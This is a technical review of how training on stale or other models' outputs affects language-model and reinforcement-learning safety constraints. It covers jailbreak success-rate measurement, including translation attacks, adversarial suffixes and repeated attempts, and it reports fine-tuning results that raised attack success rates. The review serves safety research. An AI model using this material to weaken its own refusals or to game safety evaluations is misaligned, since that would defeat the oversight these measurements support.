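# Training on old data or other models' outputs, and the weakening of safety constraints

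## Old data, other models' data and how safety constraints are measured

A language model goes through several rounds of training. The first and largest, pretraining, teaches it to predict text. The later rounds, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and observe certain limits, such as refusing to help build a weapon or staying within a budget when it acts for a user. A behavioral constraint is a limit that the model should observe in every task.

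Post-training needs example responses. The model can write them itself during training, but this is slow. In *DORA*, which describes the training system at the Chinese company Meituan, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that writing responses takes 50–80% of the time of each training step. Part of that time is spent waiting for the longest answers to finish. In one run where each step waited until every answer was complete, the longest answer was 30,720 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the mean was 3,536. Waiting for the longest answer wasted 88.5% of the generation time.

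To save resources, developers train on answers the model wrote several versions ago, downloaded answers from a stronger model, or records of what users asked and liked. The question is whether a model keeps its safety constraints less well after training on old responses or another model's responses than after training on its own fresh ones.

### Who wrote the response, and when

A policy is the rule a model or agent uses to choose its next output. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, and therefore to whole responses.

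Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with finished responses, raising the probability of each response token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score carries little information. If a model gets a math problem wrong, the score indicates that the answer was wrong but not which line contains the error. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, either by copying text that the teacher wrote or by matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

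Matching needs a measure of mismatch, and the usual one is KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes z, Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, write it as

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z)/q(z)].

The KL divergence of p from q is zero when the two distributions agree, and infinite if p gives some chance to an outcome that q rules out. Swapping p and q can change the result. If one model refuses a request half the time and another refuses it nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.51 with the first model as p and about 0.37 with the second as p.

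On-policy data are outputs sampled from the model in its current state during training. All other training data are off-policy. Off-policy data are stale if they come from an earlier version of the same model and borrowed if they come from a different model or from people.

| Who produced the response | Now | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | On-policy: a fresh rollout | Stale: a rollout from a past version |
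| Another model, or people | Borrowed: a teacher answering today's prompts | Borrowed: a published dataset, human demonstrations |

A replay buffer, which stores earlier rollouts or examples for reuse in training, usually holds stale data, meaning data from an earlier version of the same model. If it is filled with another agent's attempts, the data is borrowed. Usage logs are harder to classify because they mix model outputs with human input. The assistant's reply is stale if an earlier version of the same model wrote it and borrowed if another system did, but the user's message and thumbs-up come from a person in either case.

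In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher only grades each token, so the response is on-policy but the grades are not. Training on fresh samples need not be the compute-intensive option. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by a company that runs a model-training service, cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of openly downloadable models. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and reached a higher math score.

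Counting policy updates is a better way to measure staleness than calendar time. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) count the updates between sampling and use, averaged over the tokens of a response, because a long answer can begin under one version of the policy and end under another. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math, allowing older rollouts slowed early learning, most of all at the loosest limit of eight updates. This count is still crude, since eight small updates may barely change the probability of a given answer, so they also measured how far the probabilities of the generated tokens had drifted. Trainers often correct for this drift with importance weights, which scale an old sample by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the old one was.

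### Practicing on someone else's prefixes

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prefix, meaning everything before it. In SFT on borrowed data, the student learns to predict each of the teacher's tokens from the teacher's prefix, but in use it continues its own prefix. If its third word is one the teacher would never have chosen, the rest of the response follows from a prefix that training did not cover. This difference between the distribution of situations in training and in use is called covariate shift. Thinking Machines compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions a novice rarely reaches.

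This might affect a safety constraint. A careful teacher model never starts to comply with a harmful request, so its transcripts contain no examples of starting and then backing out. A student model trained on those transcripts gets no practice at stopping after it has begun to comply.

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions, for instance in steering a car in a racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound, with a worst-case loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If the learner errs at a rate ε on the states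 that the expert visits, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square arises because the expected number of errors over T steps on the expert's path is Tε, and each error can spoil up to T steps. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, T²ε is 100. A learner that always gets the first move wrong, but would match the expert on the other 99 states of the expert's run, has exactly this error rate. If the first wrong move takes it somewhere the expert never went, it can fail at all 100 steps, even though a test on the expert's states would put its accuracy at 99%.

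Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the current learner and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
3. Add these answers to the dataset, retrain on the whole of it, and repeat.

If ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one deviation can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the same 1% error rate over 100 steps gives a bound of 1, compared with 100 under the other bound. If a mistake can't be corrected, as when the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and this bound is then no better than the other.

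DAgger keeps all its data, so after twenty rounds most of its dataset consists of states that earlier versions of the learner reached. The bounds therefore worsen from training on states that the learner does not visit, rather than from the age of the data itself.

These bounds cover the worst problem anyone could construct, so they are poor forecasts. In the example, the bound of 100 mistakes in 100 steps carries no information, because no learner could make more. Ross and colleagues also give a formula for a known bad case, a sequence predictor that trains with the correct previous item as input and then has to use its own previous output. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, less than a third of the bound. Both bounds also include the expert's own cost. The theorem covers constraints, because "cost" can mean a violation, but a learner that perfectly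 copies a careless expert will violate them as often as the expert does.

Part of the quadratic growth depends on the training loss. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which is larger when the learner gives the expert's action a lower probability. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the performance gap between learner and expert then grows only linearly with the length of the task. This requires that some setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the expert, and that the same parameters are used at every step, as they are in today's language models. The key step in the proof compares whole runs. The learner's run and the expert's run are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whichever of the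 two one follows, and moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no further error. Under these conditions, interactive methods like DAgger have no general advantage. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as the task got longer.

I think this is somewhat reassuring for language models if the student is large enough, and less so if it is small. Language models usually sample their answers, which makes them random experts, and Foster and colleagues proved that for such experts the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. But that result also holds for interactive methods, so it is not an argument for fresh data.

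The size of the student matters more. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the student cannot represent the teacher, next-token training can produce errors that grow in proportion to sequence length, even though the same class of models contains a much better student. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this growth to the square root of the length for a simple class of models in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better in general.

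Their error arises because one set of parameters has to serve every context, not because of covariate shift. A rare context with long sequences that the model fits badly can make it fit the common contexts worse. Jiang and colleagues add that researchers still dispute how much the shift from given prefixes to ones the model wrote itself matters in practice.

### Measuring a constraint

The most common safety measure for language models is attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. A lower rate indicates a safer model. The rate depends on what evaluators count as a harmful answer and how many tries they give the attacker.

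Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

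ASR also rises with the number of attempts allowed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, had an ASR of zero when Nguyen and colleagues put the 50 requests to it once, without any attack. After 100 tries at each request, its ASR was 100% when scored by refusal phrases and 50% when scored by the model judge.

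Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates support a claim about relative safety only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. The second condition is easy to break when the training data change. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a judge's false positives directly inflate the measured rate. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and the judge catches all of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless answers and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers, the measured rates are 14.5% and 28%, even though the models are equally safe.

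Refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is simpler, but it needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR but is useless.

For simulated agents, the safety constraint is usually a limit on the total "cost" in an episode, where a step can add to the cost if, for example, the agent touches a hazard. Researchers may report the average cost per episode or the share of episodes over the limit. An agent can stay under the limit on average but still exceed it often. If the limit is 25 and an agent's cost is 0 in half its episodes and 45 in the rest, its average is 22.5, but it exceeds the limit half the time.

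Safety measurements should be based on the trained model's own behavior. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, shows that an audit on a fixed set of candidate responses can miss failures that appear only when the model writes its own. Covariate shift can therefore undermine the evaluation as well as the training.

Measuring erosion requires a score from before training, because erosion means that the model keeps a constraint less often after training than before it. Suppose a model starts with an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, and safety training lowers it to 10% with the model's own answers and to 20% with borrowed ones. The final ASR is twice as high with the borrowed data, but there was no erosion, because both trained models are safer than the original. If the model had started at 10% and ended at 20%, that would be erosion.

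### What else changes with the data

A controlled experiment would train two copies of a model on the same prompts and change only the source of the answers. This is hard because answers from different sources also differ in other ways.

Answer quality is an obvious confound when comparing a model's own outputs with another model's as training data. A stronger teacher writes better answers, which may hide the harm from training on another model's outputs, while a weak teacher may make that training look harmful even if it is not. But quality does not explain everything. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on company documents, mixing in chat answers sampled from that same model preserved its chat ability better than mixing in answers from the 32-billion-parameter version.

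Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which student models picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. A student could similarly learn how a refusal sounds without learning when to refuse, and a measure based on refusal phrases would not reveal this.

Length particularly confounds the effect of age. Hard problems draw long answers, which take longer to finish, so the stalest rollouts tend to come from the hardest problems. In Hu and colleagues' training records, quality appeared to fall as rollouts got staler, but when they compared problems of equal difficulty, rollouts up to three versions old differed by less than 0.6%. Li and colleagues note that discarding rollouts by age can also bias training toward short and easy examples.

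The labels may differ too. Much training data consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. Razeghi draws on earlier work which found that in many pairs the stated principles conflict or do not settle the choice. The annotator then decides at their own discretion. If people labeled the borrowed pairs and an automatic grader labeled the model's own, a difference in the results may come from the graders.

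The training loss tends to change with the source of the responses. Di and colleagues pair off-policy distillation with forward KL and on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and show that the two lead to different students even when the teachers are the same. A comparison of the two standard recipes therefore varies both the source of the responses and the measure of how well the student matches the teacher.

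## Simulated agents that learn safety limits from replay buffers and logs

A simulated robot's violations, such as breaking a speed limit, are easy to count because the simulator adds them up, and no judge has to interpret the result. Researchers can also run a policy many times and compare its actual violations with the learning algorithm's estimate, which reveals one way old data can weaken a constraint.

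Researchers describe such a task as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which brings a reward and a cost. Q_r(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and Q_c(s, a) is the total cost to expect. Both totals usually discount the future: an amount t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same amount now, with γ often 0.99. If d is the cost limit, the task is to

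maximize E[Q_r] subject to E[Q_c] ≤ d,

where the averages run over the states and actions that the policy itself produces.

### Putting a price on violations

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It charges λ for each unit of cost and solves

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of E[Q_r − λ(Q_c − d)].

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost and updating the penalty weight λ. λ rises if the estimated cost is above d and falls, though never below zero, if the estimate is below d. An action that brings 5 more reward and 2 more cost is worth taking when λ is 2, but not when λ is 3.

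Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the penalty in *OmniSafe*, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm. Without a penalty for speeding, the robot's average safety cost was 958 per episode. With the Lagrangian penalty and a cost limit of 25, the cost fell to 12 and the reward fell from 5,978 to 3,262.

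The method depends heavily on an accurate cost estimate. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly. But the value of the cost estimate has to be accurate, because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just over the limit and the estimate is just under it, λ falls when it should rise.

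### Why the cost estimate comes out too low

Off-policy algorithms use the mostly stale attempts in a replay buffer to train a network, the cost critic, that estimates Q_c.

Suppose that the critic's errors average zero. Its estimates will still be too low for the actions that the agent ends up choosing. While λ is above zero, each update moves the policy toward actions with a low estimated cost. Some of these actions really are cheap, and others look cheap only because the critic's error happened to be negative. If Q̂_c is the estimate and the minimum runs over the available actions, then

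E[min Q̂_c] ≤ min E[Q̂_c] = min Q_c.

Suppose two actions each have a true safety cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The pair of estimates is then (8, 8), (8, 12), (12, 8) or (12, 12), each with probability 1/4. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases and 12 in the fourth, so its expected value is 9. The agent therefore appears to comply with a limit of 9.5, although both actions break it.

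The gap widens as the number of actions grows, and with five such actions the expected minimum is about 8.1. It also widens with larger errors. Errors of ±4 on two actions give an expected minimum of 8. A replay buffer tends to make errors larger, because the current policy takes some actions that its earlier versions rarely tried. This is another case of covariate shift, here in the critic's training data.

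Temporal-difference learning then passes the error backward. This method updates the estimate for one step using the estimate for the next. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write the version that always picks the cheapest next action as

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[c + γ min Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)],

where α is the step size and s′ is the next state. Put one more decision before the example above, with two actions that each cost 1 and lead to that same choice, and ignore discounting. The true total is 11. The critic learns 1 + 9 = 10 on average for each action, and if these estimates also err by ±2, the expected minimum is 9. The shortfall has grown from 1 to 2. Each earlier decision adds another 1, and with γ = 0.99 the shortfall can approach 100.

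Fresh data do not remove this bias. Gao and colleagues compared the costs estimated by two methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with average costs over 1,000 episodes, and found that both methods consistently underestimated them. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, class both methods as on-policy, meaning that they learn from data collected by the current policy. The bias arises only when cost estimates are noisy and training searches for low estimates. Stale data add to the noise. Supervised fine-tuning on stored responses involves no such search, so if it weakens a language model's constraints, it must do so for a different reason.

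### Measured costs and a more cautious estimate

Wu and colleagues tested this account on SAC-Lagrangian, which adds the Lagrangian penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. During training they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes to approximate its true cost. On two example tasks the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did a poor job of staying under the limit. Their benchmarks included tasks where a robot has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles, and tasks where a robot runs and its speed counts as the cost. The speed limit was half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million samples.

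*OmniSafe* reports milder results. With a limit of 25, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was under the limit on five of six running tasks and 30.67 on the sixth, a two-legged walker. TD3-Lagrangian, a similar off-policy method, reached 63.27 on the four-legged robot. Using an off-policy critic evidently does not lead to constraint violations on every task.

Wu and colleagues propose using an upper confidence bound on cost. They train several critics on the same buffer, four for the runners and six for the navigation tasks, with different starting weights. The cost estimate is the critics' mean plus k times their standard deviation. If two critics put an action's cost at 8 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so k = 0.5 gives 11. The agent now correctly rejects the action under a limit of 9.5. It would also reject the action under a limit of 10.5, which the action actually meets,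 and rejecting such allowed actions loses reward.

In experiments with different values of k, setting k to zero led to many more violations, and on two button tasks the policy never settled under the limit. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value limited the reward. The full method, called CAL, adds a squared penalty to recover some of that reward. The penalty steadies the policy near the limit, so new attempts accumulate there, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the safety margin shrinks.

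The bound works only if the critics' estimates differ when they are wrong. If every critic estimates the cost at 8, the standard deviation is zero and so is the margin. Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their own method is a related problem, that its critics may become too alike on unfamiliar actions.

CAL also reuses its buffer heavily, making 20 updates for each new step on most tasks. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of updates for competing off-policy methods, rewards improved but compliance with the limit did not, so more training on the same stored attempts evidently does not correct a biased critic.

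They also ran CAL on a real advertising platform, where the bidding policy learned from historical bids and could change only once a week. The constraint was a target return on investment for each of 47,244 advertisers. In the fourth week, CAL's violation rate was 17.3%, against 19.5–23.1% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice the payments of the next-best method. The cautious estimate helped with week-old data but still left many violations.

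### Rare costs and risky exploration

An off-policy learner can collect data with a different policy from the one it is training. Some methods explore optimistically, trying actions whose reward might be high, and can incur large safety costs. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, restrains this exploration. Where the predicted cost is above the limit, it explores in a direction that should neither lower the reward nor raise the cost. It also shortens the exploratory step if a full one would take the predicted cost over the limit. To counter underestimation of costs, COX-Q uses critics that predict a range of possible costs, and on some tasks it discards the lowest predictions.

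On four speed-limited robots, with ten random seeds each, COX-Q kept the safety cost during data collection below the limit and the trained policy's cost near zero. On navigation tasks, the restrained exploration made little difference because reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps. In these tasks, the critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the agents broke the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than exploration. This makes sense, since a buffer with few violations gives the critic few examples to learn from.

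Gao and colleagues protect the constraint by storing unsafe states reached by the previous version of the policy and adding an extra cost to any state that resembles them. A cap on the size of each policy update keeps the stored states relevant. With a safety limit of 25, this method greatly reduced violations during training while keeping rewards close to those of other methods. When the researchers instead added a fixed cost to every state, rewards fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. The stored states are therefore useful because they show where the danger is, which a uniform increase in estimated cost cannot do.

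### Learning from a log alone

A replay buffer keeps growing as the agent acts. If the critic underestimates the danger of an action, the agent tries it, and the record of the result helps correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try anything until training is over. This avoids dangerous trial and error during training, but it also means that no new records can correct the critic's errors.

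The worst case is an action missing from the log. The critic has no data on it and has to extrapolate, so its estimate could be far too high or far too low. A search for low-cost actions will pick the ones whose cost the critic most underestimates.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a standard collection of logs for such problems. Its 38 tasks cover robot control, navigation and driving (*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on four of DSRL's speed-limited robots. The table gives some of the results as multiples of the cost limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

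| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the log | 4.36 | 19.04 | 12.14 | 5.38 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 8.40 | 63.94 | 14.92 | 0.07 |
| CPQ | 0.00 | 14.7 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Policies trained to copy the log exceeded the safety limit on all four robots, as one would expect if the log contains unsafe attempts. BCQ-Lagrangian also stays near the logged actions, but it seeks reward and applies a Lagrangian penalty to unsafe behavior. It did much better than plain copying on one robot but worse on the other three, where trying to improve on the log did more harm than imitating its unsafe attempts.

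CPQ assigns a high safety cost to actions outside the log. On the Ant robot, this reduced the cost to zero, but the reward was −1.01 on a scale where 0 is the worst episode in the log and 1 is the best. This agent resembles a language model that stays safe by refusing every request.

Guo and colleagues first train a generative model to imitate the logged actions, then penalize the new policy for moving away from it. They also use an upper confidence bound on cost. Their policy met all four limits, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. They prove that if the KL divergence between the new policy and the logging policy is at most ε in both directions, then

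cost(new) ≤ cost(logging) + (c_max + γA)√(2ε) / (1 − γ)².

Here c_max is the highest cost of a single step, and A measures how much costlier the logging policy's actions can be, on average in a given state, than the new policy's. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, A = 0 and ε = 0.01, the added term is about 1,414, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. The squared factor plays the same role as the squared task length in the imitation-learning bound. Staying close to the logging policy also does little to ensure safety if that policy was itself unsafe.

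A newer approach searches for low-hazard actions only among those in the log. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimate a hazard value for each state, which indicates whether the agent can still avoid every future violation. Training favors reward if it can, and reducing the violation otherwise. They set each state's hazard value near the low end of the estimates for its logged actions.

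They also train two hazard critics and use the higher estimate. In the earlier example with two actions, taking the higher of two independent estimates for each action would raise the expected minimum from 9 to 10.25, slightly above the true cost of 10. Their method met the cost limit on every DSRL task they tried, so learning from a fixed log doesn't have to break a constraint if the algorithm accounts for what is missing from the log.

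### Do on-policy methods violate less?

On-policy methods do not reliably stay under the safety limit, even though their data come from the policy they need to constrain. They also discard old attempts, so they need many more new ones. Wu and colleagues gave five on-policy methods 5 million samples each, and none met the limit on every task. CAL matched the best of them with far fewer samples.

In Ji and colleagues' tests, which ran for 10 million steps, the on-policy method CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on all eight navigation tasks, with averages from 28.84 to 48.92. Another on-policy method, CUP, exceeded it on seven and reached 173.68 on one. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, however, on-policy methods stayed within a limit of 10 but earned much less reward than off-policy methods.

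The off-policy advantage was largest in a driving simulation by Li and colleagues, who trained every method for 512,000 steps and then tested each policy in 2,000 drives per scenario. Unsafe events in training included collisions and leaving the road.

| Method | Data | Test collisions: overtaking / intersection / T-junction | Unsafe events in training, same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | On-policy | 331 / 183 / 195 | 3,697 / 4,969 / 5,513 |
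| SAC-Lagrangian | Replay buffer | 194 / 33 / 55 | 1,570 / 1,755 / 1,965 |
| CAL | Replay buffer | 186 / 23 / 36 | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 |
| ORAC variant | Replay buffer | 97 / 18 / 28 | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | Replay buffer | 99 / 12 / 21 | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 |

The on-policy method had the most collisions in every scenario, more even than SAC-Lagrangian, which does not correct for underestimation. The ORAC variant, which explores optimistically without COX-Q's restraint, had few collisions when overtaking, but 887 of its 2,000 drives ran out of time.

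These results come from one random seed, and 512,000 steps is about a twentieth of what the on-policy methods had in *OmniSafe*. CPPO-PID might have caught up with more training. But if training takes place in the real world, the extra episodes add to the total safety cost. For example, an on-policy learner that needs 10,000 episodes and stays exactly at a limit of 25 per episode accumulates a cost of 250,000. An off-policy learner that runs at double the limit but needs only 1,000 episodes accumulates 50,000.

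None of these comparisons varies only the age of the data. PPO and SAC also explore and update the policy differently, so we cannot tell from the driving results whether stale data helped or SAC was the better algorithm for the task. A cleaner test would train one algorithm twice, with the same number of updates, and vary only the maximum age of the data in its replay buffer.

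## Teaching a new task with the model's own answers or another model's

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken a language model's constraints through catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at things the new data do not cover. For example, a model fine-tuned on arithmetic can get worse at refusing harmful requests.

### Rewriting borrowed answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The first used the original answers in seven public datasets. The second, which they call self-distillation fine-tuning, used answers the model wrote itself when given each question, with the original answer as a guide. For math problems, they kept the model's answer only if its final result matched the original.

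They then gave each model harmful requests followed by a string of text that attackers use to get around refusals. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a refusal phrase. The table restates the results as attack success rates (ASR). Before training, the rate was 11.2%.

| Training data | ASR, original answers | ASR, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 12.7% | 5.6% |
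| GSM8K (school math) | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| MagiCoder (code) | 16.4% | 11.4% |
| Alpaca (mixed tasks) | 47.3% | 13.9% |
| Dolly (mixed tasks) | 73.5% | 27.3% |
| LIMA (mixed tasks) | 41.9% | 21.9% |
| OpenHermes (mixed tasks) | 38.5% | 12.5% |

Training on the original answers raised the ASR on all seven datasets, and training on rewritten answers always left it lower than the originals did. After training on rewritten math answers, though, the ASR was still three times its starting value. The model solved 34.4% of GSM8K test problems after training on the rewritten answers and 31.9% after training on the originals, so the lower ASR wasn't simply a result of learning less. The result was similar for a newer model, Llama 3 8B, on OpenFunctions, where the ASR went from 5.2% to 20.2% with the original answers and to 3.9% with rewritten ones.

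Yang and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of answers. The more rewritten answers they used, the better the model did on safety and on other tests. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks barely changed with either kind, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss of safety.

Refusal phrases are a weak measure, though, and here they may favor the rewritten data. A model trained on its own wording probably keeps its usual refusal phrases, while a model trained on other people's wording might refuse in words that aren't on the list. The model also wrote all the rewritten answers before training began, so the experiment compares the model's old answers, rather than fresh ones, with other people's answers.

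### Four ways to teach the same task

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, added fresh data to the comparison. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The answers came from four sources:

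- **SFT:** correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.
- **Self-SFT:** correct answers from the model itself, which wrote five per prompt before training. These go stale as training proceeds.
- **Iterative-SFT:** correct answers from the model itself, with a new set at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts).
- **RL:** answers that the model writes for each update.

The RL training used GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If two of five answers are right, training makes the right ones more likely, with a weight of about 1.2 each, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of about 0.8 each.

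The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. REINFORCE is a simpler RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group.

| Model and method | IFEval: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
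| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

When Llama 8B learned MMLU from the 70B model's answers, it lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it learned more and lost nothing on those tasks. The Countdown comparison is less fair. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran part of the study in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* and found that the released Countdown answers contain no reasoning steps. SFT therefore taught the model to answer without reasoning, whereas GRPO let it work through the problem first.

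### How much of the drop is a loss of safety?

The 38.5-point drop is an average over five tasks. Three test ability: MATH, which consists of math problems, and whichever two of IFEval, MMLU and Countdown the model did not train on. The other two test safety. WildJailbreak tests resistance to jailbreaks, and WildGuardTest tests refusal of harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues give no separate safety scores, so the drop does not measure the erosion of safety constraints.

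That average does imply some loss of safety, however. Five scores that fall by 38.5 points on average lose 192.5 points in total. Using the released evaluation code, Joshi and colleagues measured a starting IFEval score of 44.0% for Llama 8B. Its starting Countdown score was at most 39.6%, because GRPO later added 60.4 points. Even if the model had started with a perfect MATH score and fallen to zero on all three ability tests, that would account for only 183.6 points. The two safety scores must therefore have fallen by about 9 points or more combined. If the model started at 50% on MATH, which is more realistic, they fell by at least about 59.

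Part of this loss may come from broken answers rather than a greater readiness to help with harm. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training. It fell to 23.5%, 11.6% and 0% after SFT on the three tasks, but stayed above 41% after RL. The model that scored 0% had probably stopped writing usable answers. In Joshi and colleagues' own experiments with Qwen 7B, the highest learning rate cut scores by 20–49 points on tests that need a written response, as both safety sets do, but by only 3–8 points on multiple-choice tests.

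The near-zero drops under GRPO don't prove that safety was intact either, since a gain on MATH could offset a loss on WildJailbreak. The training rewarded only correct answers. Safety audits of reasoning models trained with RL are a more direct test of how RL affects refusals.

### Answers the model wrote before training

Self-SFT, which trains the model on its own answers, did not prevent the forgetting, as it should have if another model's answers were the cause. The next table gives the average drop for the two smallest models. The number in parentheses is the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task.

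| Model and new task | Self-SFT (own initial answers) | SFT (70B model's answers) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
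| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

In three of the six cases, the model's own initial answers did more damage than the 70B model's. On MMLU, Llama 1B lost 34.6 points with its own answers and 28.9 with the 70B model's.

Refreshing the answers largely solved the problem. Chen and colleagues found that Iterative-SFT on two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as the new tasks, matched or beat the new-task accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT both use answers from the untrained model in the first epoch, but from the second epoch on, Self-SFT repeats those answers while Iterative-SFT samples new ones. *TMS* (2026) similarly attributes forgetting to training a changing model on fixed answers.

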